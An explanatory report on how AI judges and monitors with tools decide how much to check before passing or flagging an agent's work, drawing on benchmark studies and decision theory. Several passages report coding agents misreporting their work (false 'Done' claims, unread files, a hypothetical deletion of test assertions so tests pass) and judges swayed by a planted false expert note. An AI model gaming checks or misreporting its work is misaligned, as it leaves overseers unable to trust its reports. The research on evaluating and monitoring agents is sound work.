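# How much AI judges with tools check before they give a verdict

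## What does an AI judge with tools do, and what counts as checking too little?

An AI judge is an AI model that gives a verdict on the output or actions of another AI system. Developers use judges to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to repeat whatever scores well. A judge that watches an agent (a model that acts through software tools) at work is called a monitor. Developers began using AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic scores, which mostly measure overlap with a reference answer, fail on work that has no single correct wording. A large language model can apply a written rubric to many cases quickly.

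In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads a case, such as an answer, a code change or the transcript of an agent's run, and gives a verdict without gathering more evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the case, C is the context supplied with it (instructions, a rubric, perhaps a reference answer), J is the judge and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has only x, C and what the model learned in training to go on. That is often enough to judge style or clarity. It fails when the verdict depends on something in files, databases or running programs that the transcript does not fully record, or on a fact about the world that the model does not know.

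### The test-conversion example

Suppose a coding agent is asked to move a project's 40 test files from one testing framework to another. It reports that it converted all the tests and that they pass. The judge must pass the work or flag it. Reading the report takes almost no effort. The judge can also open the diff, which is the line-by-line record of what the agent changed, or run the tests itself.

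Each option can reveal different faults. Running the tests shows whether any fail. It does not show that the agent deleted a test's assertions, the lines that compare actual results with expected ones, because a test without assertions passes no matter what the code does. The judge can see that deletion in the diff for that test's file. If the judge passes the work because the report is clear and confident, it has made a surface judgment, which is a verdict based on how the case reads, without any check of the facts behind it.

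The example is invented, but reports of this kind are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. The false claim often appeared alongside tests that had really passed. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Another tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, saw the test pass in 19 milliseconds and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A judge that reran those tests would presumably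 have seen them pass again.

Judges that work only from the record have trouble with such cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five judge models could tell false successes from true ones on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents. No configuration scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of completion, whether or not the actions had changed anything.

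Direct access to the facts can bring verdicts much closer to those of human graders. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, a language-model judge that worked from the action trace and selected screenshots agreed with human graders on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that read the actual state of the application agreed on 113. The program was hand-written for its tasks, so the comparison shows the value of that evidence but not whether an AI judge would have known to look for it.

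### The judge as a sequence of checks

For judges that can look, You and colleagues give a formal description. An agentic judge, in their definition, builds its verdict through explicit checking operations and uses the results. With t counting the steps, the process is:

a(t) ~ π(· | s(t))

o(t) = Ω(a(t))

s(t+1) = u(s(t), a(t), o(t))

ŷ = g(s(T))

The state s(t) contains the information the judge has so far. The initial state s(0) contains the agent's report and the judge's instructions. Given the current state, the policy π assigns a probability to each possible next action, and a(t) is the action the judge takes, such as running the tests. Ω is whatever responds to the action, and o(t) is the observation it returns, perhaps "412 passed". The update u adds the observation to the state, and the cycle repeats. At the stopping time T, the judge makes no further checks, and g turns the final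 state into a verdict.

Under this description, the policy may prescribe a sequence (run the tests, open the diff, give a verdict) or choose each action based on the last observation. T can also be fixed or depend on what the judge finds. The survey's definition includes some processes that add no outside evidence, such as one judge reassessing a case after reading another's reasons, but it excludes counting votes from several judges. Here, "check" refers more narrowly to a single action by which the judge obtains evidence it was not given. Code execution and search are the most common checks among the 34 tool-using judges whose interfaces the survey tallied.

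### Whether to check, what to check, when to stop

π and T cover three separate decisions. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges with tools, lists nearly the same three as the basic difficulties of the job: when the judge needs to interact with the environment, how to use the tools, and what evidence is sufficient.

Some AI judges follow a fixed rule about when to check, such as sending every case that involves code to a code runner. Others decide from the prompt alone unless the evidence in it seems weak. The second design saves money, but it makes checking depend on the judge's first impression, so a well-written false report can make a good impression and go unchecked.

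Some judges in the survey list case-specific questions before they start, and others choose each question based on what they have just found. Either way, a check helps only if its result could differ between good work and bad. If the agent deleted assertions, a judge can run the test suite three times, see it pass each time, and learn nothing, because the suite would also pass after an honest conversion.

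The stopping rule is whatever determines when the judge stops checking and gives its verdict. It may be the end of a plan, agreement among several judges, a verdict that has stopped changing, or an assessment that the evidence is sufficient. You et al. point out that none of these signals by itself shows that the judge's confidence is justified. Even a judge that assesses the evidence well may not stop at a sensible point. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that question-answering agents rarely stopped searching even after judging their own results useless.

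### Why the number of tool calls is a poor measure

Verification effort is the checking a judge does on a case, measured by the number of checks, the time and compute they take, and what they could reveal. The number is the easiest to record and the least informative. Suppose the deleted assertions are in the fortieth test file. One judge lists the directory and opens nine other files, all properly converted, so it makes ten calls and misses the fault. Another judge searches the whole diff for removed assertions and finds the fault in one call. Time and compute vary as widely, since a single call may open a ten-line file or start a test suite that runs for an hour.

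The best figures on this point come from agents reviewing files, not from judges, although the work is similar. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of documents or code that fitted within each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file untouched. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as touched if one line unique to it appeared anywhere in a tool result. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

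The researchers had also planted defects and registered in advance which lines a reader would need to spot each one. The agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all those lines had entered its context, and 1.8% of the time when some or all were missing. So a useful measure of a review is whether it reached the decisive evidence, meaning the evidence that settles whether the correct verdict is pass or flag. Counting calls or opened files doesn't measure this.

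A judge can read the relevant evidence and still fail to use it. One judge in Shi and colleagues' benchmark had to decide whether an agent had fixed a bug in a neural network. The bug was a layer set to accept 256 input channels when it needed 512. The judge read the entire file, hundreds of lines, and traced the consequences of the agent's irrelevant edit at length. It never considered whether the layer's dimensions were right, even though its inspection would count as thorough if measured by tool calls, lines read or words of reasoning.

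### Under-investigation and the failures that resemble it

A judge under-investigates when it stops even though a further check, or a short series of them, was worth the resources it was expected to use. A check's worth, or value of information, is how much it reduces expected loss by changing the judge's decision. The definition includes a series because the first check can be worthless alone. For example, a directory listing settles nothing about the test conversion, but it may show which file to open.

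The standard applies to the judge's decision to stop, given what it knew at the time. Suppose opening the diff costs a few cents and a bad conversion would let bugs through for months. A judge that passes the work based only on the report has then under-investigated, even if the conversion turns out to be fine. A judge that ran the tests and read the diff may have stopped at the right point, even if it missed a fault that only a week of analysis would have exposed. The number of wrong verdicts therefore doesn't measure how often judges under-investigate.

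Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, use the same term more narrowly. They had judges with tools rule on agents' runs, then rule again with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. They classed a reversal as under-investigation if the judge searched less than it had without the note and stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note. This definition is practical to apply because it compares the judge with itself, but it cannot detect a judge that checks too little in both conditions.

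Their experiment also shows that a judge can check enough and still give a wrong verdict. In one case the judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had migrated, and then failed the run anyway because of the note. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, and it accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals in the two Claude models they tested. More checks would not obviously have helped, since the judge had already found the correct answer.

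Lack of access is different from checking too little. A judge with no tool for opening the diff is not at fault for not reading it, and the fix is to supply the tool. Misreading means that the judge obtained the evidence but misunderstood it. Shi and colleagues sorted the errors of one judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, across seven kinds of task. With its extended reasoning mode off, missing or omitted tool calls accounted for between almost none and about 22% of errors, depending on the task. Misread tool output accounted for 40% to 67%, and faulty reasoning from correct evidence for 11% to 54%.

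Those shares suggest that checking too little causes a minority of this judge's errors, but the categories are rough. In the example given for omitted tool calls, the judge did look for a required file, found it missing and concluded that the run had failed, but the system somehow recorded a pass. The neural-network case is classed as misreading, although the judge never considered the line that mattered. The table also doesn't show how many errors in the other columns one more check would have corrected.

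A judge can also check too much. Extra checks take time and money, and the delay matters most for a monitor that has to intervene while an agent is still working. Demanding more proof can also make the verdict worse. The detector that Yang and colleagues built to find unfaithful claims flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had confirmed afterwards that the file existed. The records showed that the file had been absent beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim.

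### Misses, false alarms, base rates and calibration

That last error was a false alarm, a good case that the judge flags. A miss is a bad case that it passes. The base rate is the share of cases that are bad before anyone examines them, and it strongly affects what a verdict is worth. Take a judge that misses 20% of bad test conversions and flags 10% of good ones, and give it 1,000 cases:

| Base rate | Bad cases caught | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Passed cases that are bad |
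|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

The judge is equally good in both rows. At the low base rate, most of its flags are wrong, but its passes are fairly reliable. At the high base rate, its flags are usually right, but nearly one in five of its passes is a bad case. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. At a base rate of 5%, a judge that passes everything unread is right 95% of the time and misses every bad case.

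Both error rates are needed for the same reason. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 50 transcripts containing a decision the user should hear about and 50 without one. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the raw transcripts, flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so it barely distinguished the two. Papers also use these terms differently. In *AJ-Bench*, a "positive" is a successful run, so a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepted, which this report calls a miss.

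A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the cases it gives a 10% chance of being bad, about 10% should be bad. If 30% of them are bad, the judge puts the risk of passing them at a third of its true level, and a check well worth making can seem like a waste of money.

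## Does more checking make verdicts more accurate?

Tools usually make an AI judge's verdicts more accurate, but the gain varies widely, and in some experiments accuracy falls. The most informative experiments give the same model the same cases twice, once with tools and once without.

### The same judge with and without tools

Shi and colleagues ran this comparison on their benchmark, AJ-Bench, which contains 155 tasks and 516 labelled transcripts from three domains. In the search domain, the judge decides whether facts that an agent found on the web are correct. In the data domain, an agent has reorganised files or changed a database. In the third, an agent has edited a PowerPoint, Word or Excel document through its graphical interface. For the last two domains, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the computer's final state, so that a judge with tools could inspect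 the files, database or document directly.

The benchmark scores judges by F1, which combines precision P (the share of passed cases that are good) with recall R (the share of good cases that the judge passes):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table multiplies F1 by 100. All its figures are averages over seven types of task.

| Judge | Tools | F1 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | no | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
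| GPT-5-mini | yes | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models. GPT-5-mini had fewer false alarms and missed fewer bad cases. DeepSeek halved its false alarms but still missed a third of the bad cases, and its miss rate rose from 21% to 36% on the search tasks that required several linked lookups. This may be because a judge without tools tends to reject what it cannot confirm, while a judge with a browser can find partial support for a wrong answer and accept it.

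F1 doesn't show this, because it doesn't count bad cases that were correctly flagged. Based on the published error rates, a judge that passed every case without reading it would have an F1 of about 67, higher than either model scored without tools. The miss rate would matter more for a monitor, whose main job is to catch bad actions, and it fell by 11 points for one model and 4 for the other.

A stronger model can make up for some missing evidence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. All the models date from 2025, so the experiment is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its current size.

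The gain also depended on the task. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks and by 2 on database tasks, although the PowerPoint figure comes from only 42 transcripts. Shi and colleagues then tried four more models on three of the task types. Tools raised F1 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

### More turns and more thought

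To test the effect of more checking, rather than of having tools at all, Shi and colleagues set limits of between 1 and 32 turns for DeepSeek on the office and file tasks. F1 rose with the limit on all four types of task, with most of the gain at the low end. But a judge that would stop after six turns anyway behaves the same under a limit of 8 as under a limit of 32. The gains may therefore shrink at higher limits because later checks reveal little, or because the judge rarely makes them.

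More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 with its extended reasoning off and 77.1 with it on. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for judges without tools. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in one judge, QwQ-32B, changed its agreement with the reference scores by at most 0.3 points in each of 24 comparisons. One would expect this if the judges lacked evidence, because thinking longer about a transcript cannot reveal a file that the transcript leaves out.

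Repeated review brings diminishing returns. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested agents that revised their work after a critic model had reviewed it. Average task accuracy was 62.7% after one round of review, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. The second round had opposite effects on two of the models, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. These figures measure the accuracy of the revised work, not the critic's verdicts, so a drop could mean the critic was wrong or the agent made a poor revision.

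The number of tool calls is even weaker evidence. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a judge that could run Python up to three times per case made an average of 1.60 calls before correct verdicts and 1.34 before incorrect ones. Problems that are easy to test with code may also be easier to judge, so the difference doesn't show that the extra calls produced the correct verdicts. Even without Python, the judge was much better than the base model because it followed a structured procedure for verifying each solution.

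### Evidence the judge cannot see

A judge can check carefully and still miss a fault that its tools don't show. In *OpenComputer*, the judge matched human graders less often than a fixed program did, even though it read the record of the agent's actions, picked the steps most likely to matter for each requirement and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also ask for more screenshots, but each of these checks only returned another picture of the screen.

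In one task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both into one. The correct and incorrect results look nearly identical in a screenshot, but a program that reads the workbook can tell them apart immediately. In another case, the decisive evidence was an error line in a terminal and a missing output file. A screenshot of a terminal shows only the lines visible at that moment, and the judge could not list the files.

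The fixed programs also made mistakes. One looked for photo tags in a database file where the photo editor no longer stored them, so it failed four requirements that the agent had met. A language-model judge working from the screenshots passed all four. The researchers found 76 such program errors by comparing the programs with a language-model judge on 450 simple tasks, and repaired 68. On the 120 tasks with human grades, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with those grades from 85.2% to 94.1%. The screenshot judge agreed on 95 of the 120, or 79%, so more than half of the programs' final lead over it came from the repairs.

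A more recent study, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), graded 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent against 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. Its F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a judge finds the requirements that the agent failed to meet. With a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a judge that saw only the agent's final response scored 0.65, while the researchers' own judge, Sauron, which could query both the transcript and the stored data, scored 0.96. On a smaller test set, removing Sauron's access to the transcript lowered its F1 by 0.15. Some requirements concern the agent's conduct, such as whether it consulted a bank account before reporting a total, and the final files may not show this.

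A judge that lacks the decisive evidence can still appear to catch faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct customer-support runs, including four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. But the request and reply were the same in the fault-free versions, and the judge flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

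### Cases the judge can settle by reading

Tools help less when the text already contains what the judge needs. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models that reason without tools, on three benchmarks (RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) in which the judge picks the better of two fixed responses. The agentic judges did not consistently do better. The best of them, TIR-Judge, which was trained to run code while judging, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench against 73.9% for the best model without tools, but 66.7% against 67.7% on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges scored lower than all three models without tools on both benchmarks.

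This comparison is weak evidence against checking because the judges differ in their underlying models and training as well as in their tools. One of the five mainly combines the opinions of several verifiers and gathers no outside evidence. You et al. also caution that fixed response pairs only partly test evidence-seeking.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) had small open models judge factual answers with and without retrieved passages. Retrieval helped in every configuration, but the gain varied widely with the kind of question. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, one 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 44% to 88% accuracy when judging answers from a small model. On TriviaQA, where the judge more often knew the answer already, the same judge gained between 3 and 13 points.

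Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found both gains and losses with a single system. Their judge selected which of its tools (a web fact-checker, a code runner and an arithmetic checker) suited a pair of responses, ran them, and then picked the better response. If no tool seemed useful, an ordinary judge chose instead.

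The largest gains came on hard programming problems. Without tools, one of the stronger judges, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt, preferred the correct solution only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Running the code raised this to 72%. All the judges without tools tended to prefer the incorrect code, perhaps because GPT-4 had written it and they favoured its style. On simple programming problems, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, possibly because the process of running code introduced errors.

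Fact-checking made verdicts on long factual answers more accurate, but the size of the gain depended on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a detailed prompt that asked it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools, and fact-checking added only 2 points. In mathematics, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than every tool-using version on one set of problems and worse than them on another.

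Some errors came from checking the wrong thing. For certain dangerous requests, the correct verdict was to prefer the response that refused, but the judge sometimes fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 errors made with tools on general tasks and found that the judge had used an unsuitable tool in 9 of them.

The same study also tested GPT-4o with direct access to web search and a code runner, without the fixed sequence of steps. This produced no notable improvement on any of four datasets, and the model often failed to give its verdict in a usable format. Earlier prototypes that left more choices to the model had also been unreliable. This result may reflect GPT-4o more than judges in general, since most of the judges in AJ-Bench improved with tools while deciding for themselves when to use them.

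### Evidence the judge misreads

Verma and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which judges are given the correct answer and don't need to search for it. The judges scored sequences of tool calls that an agent had planned, with or without the correct sequence beside them. A fixed program scored each plan against the correct sequence, and the researchers measured how closely each judge's scores matched the program's. Seeing the correct sequence raised agreement for some judges, including QwQ-32B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two judges lost agreement mostly on whether the calls were in the right order.

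The researchers attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the judge treats the reference as the only acceptable answer and penalises other plans that would also work. To test the explanation, they replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task. On hard tasks, Gemini's agreement was 84.6% with no reference and 78.9% with either the correct or the unrelated one. They took this as confirmation, but if Gemini had treated an unrelated answer as the only acceptable one, its agreement should have fallen much further. It seems at least as likely that having a reference made Gemini harsher, whatever the reference contained.

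Judges with tools also fail to use evidence they have. In the experiment by Sanayei and colleagues, another agentic judge had access to both the transcript and the stored data, like Sauron, but scored 0.52, below the judge that saw only the final response. Its developers designed it for code generation, which may explain part of the failure. A second agentic judge, given the full transcript and the stored data, could not handle planted conflicts between what the agent claimed and what the data showed, and flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron compares the two sources and has a separate step that checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. Removing that step lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.03.

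Extra evidence can make verdicts less accurate. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge edited Word documents, it scored 76.9 with screenshots, 72.2 with a text description of the screen's contents, and 54.5 with both. These numbers are rough because they come from only 24 transcripts, but Gemini 3 Flash showed the same drop.

A narrow question makes evidence easier to find and interpret. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested an agentic judge on financial spreadsheets, one criterion at a time. Each of the 109 criteria had a clean version and a deliberately faulty one. The judge raised a false alarm in one of 327 verdicts on clean versions and missed the fault in 11 of 327 verdicts on faulty ones. Each fault unambiguously violated the criterion being checked, so a judge that has to work out for itself what might be wrong will probably do worse.

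The experiments suggest that checking improves accuracy when the decisive evidence lies outside the text, a tool reaches it and the judge reads it correctly. All three conditions must hold, so their rates multiply. Suppose a judge would pass 100 bad test conversions after reading only the agent's report, and the decisive evidence for 80 of them is in the diff. If the judge opens the right part of the diff half the time and recognises the fault in 80% of those cases, it catches 80 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32. If more checking leads it to open the right part 75% of the time, it catches 48. It still misreads the evidence in 12 of the 60 cases where it opens the right part, and opening more files may not help with those.

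## When is another check worth its cost?

Every check takes time and money, so a judge needs a way to decide whether to make the next one. In decision theory, a check is worth making if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) worked this out for business problems, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the same reasoning to a company bidding for a contract. The most the company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid in advance is the amount that knowing it would add to the company's expected profit.

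### Expected loss and the choice of verdict

Take the test conversion again, with invented costs. Passing a bad conversion costs 100, because bugs will reach users. Flagging a good one costs 5, because a developer has to look at it for nothing. Correct verdicts cost nothing. If p is the probability that the conversion is bad, given everything the judge knows so far, the expected losses are:

pass: 100p

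flag: 5(1 − p)

The two expected costs are equal when p = 5/105, or about 4.8%. Above that probability the judge should flag, so it should flag a conversion with a 10% chance of being bad even though that conversion is probably fine. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs.

The calculation adds the cost of a check to the cost of a wrong verdict, so both must be in the same unit. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a search in which reading a document costs £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation. If each relevant document saves that much regardless of the others, a document is worth reading when its chance of being relevant is above 2.5%. Costs that have no market price can often be converted to money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that a manager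 who would pay about D dollars to avoid an administrative nuisance should count it as a cost of D dollars.

For a monitor, part of a check's cost is delay, which does more harm if the agent is doing damage in the meantime. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that their analysis needs only trivial changes when the cost depends on the true state in this way. If the delay adds 2 to the cost whenever the work is bad, and 4% of the work is bad, it adds 0.08 to the expected cost.

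### Perfect and imperfect information

The value of perfect information is the largest loss the judge should accept in exchange for learning for certain whether the conversion is good. With that knowledge it would never make an error, so the value equals the expected loss of the best verdict it could give now. At a base rate of 4%, the expected loss is 4 for passing and 4.80 for flagging, so the judge would pass the conversion, and perfect information is worth 4.

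No real check can be worth more than perfect information, so the judge should give its verdict if perfect information would be worth less than the cost of any available check. This limit also applies partway through an investigation, because further checks can never save more than the expected loss that remains. But even when perfect information would be worth far more than a check costs, that doesn't by itself justify another check, because the available checks may reveal almost nothing.

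Suppose the judge has a check that gives a positive result (a sign of trouble) for 90% of bad conversions and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 conversions at a base rate of 4%, 40 are bad and 960 are good, so the check is positive for 36 bad ones and 48 good ones. A conversion with a positive result therefore has a 36/84, or 43%, chance of being bad, and the judge should flag it. Of the 916 conversions with a negative result, only 4 are bad, or 0.44%, so the judge should pass those. The total loss is 4 × 100 for the misses plus 48 × 5 for the false alarms, which is 640, or 0.64 per conversion. Without the check, the loss was 4 per conversion, so the check is worth up to 3.36 per conversion.

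The general formula, with v for the verdict, L for the loss and z for the result of the check, is:

value of the check = min over v of E[L(v)] − E over z of (min over v of E[L(v) | z])

The left-hand term is the expected loss of the best verdict now. The right-hand term is the average expected loss if the judge sees the check's result before choosing the best verdict. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference the expected value of sample information, and the difference minus the check's cost the expected net gain of sampling.

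The table applies the formula to other base rates. The expected loss in the third column is also the value of perfect information.

| Base rate | Best verdict without a check | Expected loss | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | pass | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1% | pass | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 4% | pass | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| 10% | flag | 4.50 | 3.28 |
| 30% | flag | 3.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% | flag | 2.50 | 0 |

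The check is most useful when the probability is near the 4.8% threshold, where a small amount of evidence can change the verdict. At 50%, the check is useless even though the judge is most uncertain about the conversion, because a negative result would only lower the probability to 9.5%, which is still above the threshold, so the judge would flag either way.

At a base rate of 0.2%, the judge should instead pass the conversion whatever the check finds, because even a positive result raises the probability only to 3.5%, which is below the threshold. If it flagged on a positive result anyway, its expected loss would rise from 0.20 to 0.27, because the false alarms would add more loss than the avoided misses would remove. A check has no value when no result would change the verdict, which is the case here whenever the base rate is below about 0.28% or above about 32%.

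The best check also depends on the base rate of bad conversions. For example, a broad check catches 99% of bad conversions but also flags 20% of good ones, while a narrow check catches 60% of bad ones and flags 1% of good ones. If 1% of conversions are bad, the broad check is worth nothing and the narrow one is worth 0.55. If 10% are bad, the broad check is worth 3.50 and the narrow one is worth 0.46.

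A judge also has to use the correct threshold, or a good check may not help. Suppose it is told to decide whether the conversion is more likely bad than good. This sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if misses and false alarms are equally bad. At a base rate of 4%, a positive result raises the probability that the conversion is bad to only 43%, so this judge passes every conversion even with the check, and its expected loss stays at 4.

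### When two checks are worth more than one

At a base rate of 0.2%, a single check is worth nothing, but adding a second can make checking worthwhile. The judge runs one check and, only if the result is positive, runs a second that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. Two positive results raise the probability that the conversion is bad to 39%, and the judge should flag it. The expected loss per conversion is about 0.05, with 0.038 from misses and 0.012 from false alarms. This plan therefore saves about 0.15 per conversion before subtracting the cost of the checks. Since only 5.2% of conversions need the second check, the judge makes 1.05 checks on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.14.

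A judge that considers only the next check would pass the conversion without checking anything, because no single result could change its verdict. If a check costs 0.05, this judge starts checking only when the risk reaches 0.33%, while a judge that plans two checks ahead starts at about 0.08%. Between those two levels, the first judge investigates too little because it considers checks one at a time, even if all its probabilities are correct.

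This one-step, or myopic, reasoning can stop too early but never too late. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that whenever the myopic rule continues, the best possible rule does too. Stopping now is correct if the myopic rule would stop now and in every situation that further checks could lead to. At 0.2% this condition isn't met, because the myopic rule would continue after a positive result.

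A check can also be a necessary step towards another, as when a directory listing shows the judge which file to open. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on agents that choose which tools to acquire for a task, describes the extreme case, where a set of tools has value only when complete. An agent that needs two tools and has neither gains nothing from acquiring just one. The next tool's value is then roughly the probability that it completes the set, rather than the probability that it is relevant. In the paper's simpler model, where the gains from tools add up, the agent should continue if the next tool, or the next several together, would bring more than they cost.

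Myopic reasoning can still be useful in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that the assumption behind it is "untenable in general", but they also used it in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for exploring possible moves, while examining significantly fewer positions. Judges may face the problem more often than game programs do, because serious misconduct by an agent plausibly has a base rate well below 1%, and a single alarm is least likely to justify a flag when the base rate is that low.

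*Learning to select computations* (2017) bounds the value of starting an investigation using two values that are easier to calculate. The value of starting is at least the myopic value and at most the value of perfect information. In the example, these bounds are 0 and 0.20, and the two-check plan's value of 0.15 lies between them.

### Backward induction

Backward induction is the exact way to plan several checks. It starts with the last possible decision and works back to the present. An example is the earlier conversion with a 0.2% risk, with a penalty of 0.05 per check and a limit of two checks.

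1. After two checks, the judge gives whichever verdict has the lower expected loss.
2. After one positive result, passing has an expected loss of 3.48. Checking again and then giving the best verdict has one of 0.64, including the price, so the judge should check.
3. After one negative result, passing has an expected loss of 0.02, which is less than the price of a check. The judge should stop.
4. At the start, passing has an expected loss of 0.20. Checking costs 0.05, plus a 5.2% chance of the 0.64 in step 2 and a 94.8% chance of the 0.02 in step 3, for a total of 0.10. The judge should check.

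When the judge values the first check, it considers what it would do next, which the myopic rule leaves out. This takes a lot of calculation. Ten checks with two possible results each can leave the judge in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, situations, since each check may be positive, negative or not yet made. A real judge also cannot list all the checks it might make.

### Wald's sequential test

The solution is much simpler when the judge can repeat the same kind of check indefinitely, with independent errors. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture in the QuantEcon economics series, recounts the wartime problem that led to this solution. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better, and the standard method was to fix the number of test firings in advance, at perhaps 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer might see the answer after a few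 hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed deciding after every observation whether to accept, reject or continue. Applied to a judge, the test keeps a running likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(results so far | bad) / P(results so far | good)

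The judge flags the work when Λ reaches an upper threshold A, passes it when Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise checks again. To hold the false-alarm rate near α and the miss rate near β, Wald set A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). For error rates of about 1% each, A is 99 and B is 0.0101. In the example, a positive result multiplies Λ by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a negative result multiplies it by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Two positive results take Λ to 324, so the judge flags the work. Two negative results take Λ to 0.0111, just above B, so the judge needs a third before it can pass the work. One positive and one negative result leave Λ at 1.9, close to its starting value.

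The formulas for A and B are approximate and usually keep error rates below their targets. In a simulation in the same lecture, with targets of 5% and 10%, the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, and the test needed 1.59 observations on average. An informative observation can move the ratio well past a threshold, so the final evidence is often stronger than the test required.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The two-check plan shows how stopping once the verdict is settled saves checks. Running both checks on every conversion and flagging only when both are positive would give the same verdicts, but would take 2 checks per conversion instead of an average of 1.05, because a negative first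 result already settles most cases.

Wald's formulas start from target error rates, which leaves open what those targets should be. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* starts instead from a base rate, the two error costs and a price c per check. If J(p) is the lowest expected total cost the judge can achieve from probability p, then:

J(p) = min{ cost of a miss × p, cost of a false alarm × (1 − p), c + E[J(p′)] }

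The three terms are the costs of passing, flagging and checking again, and p′ is the probability after the next result. This is backward induction without a last step. The lecture traces the method's origins to 1949 work by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues. The solution is again a pair of thresholds, now on p. They stay the same however many checks the judge has made, so the cost of earlier checks should not affect whether it continues.

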